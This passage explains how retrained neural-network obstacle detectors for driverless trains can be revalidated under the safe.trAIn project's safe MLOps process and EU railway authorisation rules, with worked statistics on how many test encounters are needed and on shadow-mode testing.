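Once a neural network has passed its assessment, it changes only if developers retrain it, which they will want to do when recordings from service reveal a weakness. But retraining can alter parameters throughout the network, so a new version that is better at detecting people at dusk may miss some obstacles that the old one detected.

safe.trAIn's answer is a process called safe MLOps, in which every change to the model or data goes through all the safety checks again. Software reruns the tests and updates the affected parts of the safety case. The partners tried out automatic validation reports for the track detector and one of the fusion stages. This saves a great deal of clerical work, but it does not renew the approval. Zeller and Schnitzer place an independent assessment before the system enters service, and note that software cannot carry out reviews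 or interpret every metric.

In railway law, retraining is a change to an authorised vehicle. Directive 2016/797 requires a new authorisation if the change could reduce the vehicle's overall level of safety. Under the CSM-RA, the company must also judge whether the change is significant, using criteria such as the consequences of a failure, the novelty and complexity of the change, and how easily it can be monitored and reversed. Retraining an obstacle detector is easy to reverse, because the operator can reload the old version, but a failure could be fatal and hard to notice. A cautious company would treat the new version as unproven, even if the training data changed only slightly.

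Comparing the new version with the approved one does not save much testing. Suppose both process the same 299 new encounters and the new version detects every obstacle that the old one does. At 95% confidence, the new version could still miss an obstacle that the old one detects in up to 1% of encounters. If the old version missed 1% of obstacles, the new one could miss nearly 2%. Limiting the possible increase to 0.1 percentage points takes 2,995 encounters.

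Developers could also run the new version in shadow mode while the approved one controls the train, and check the recordings whenever the two disagree. This exposes nobody to an untested detector, but evidence would accumulate slowly. The fleet in the earlier example, which meets 20 relevant obstacles a year, would need about 15 years to collect 299 encounters. An operator that wants to update its detectors more often will have to rely mainly on staged and simulated tests.
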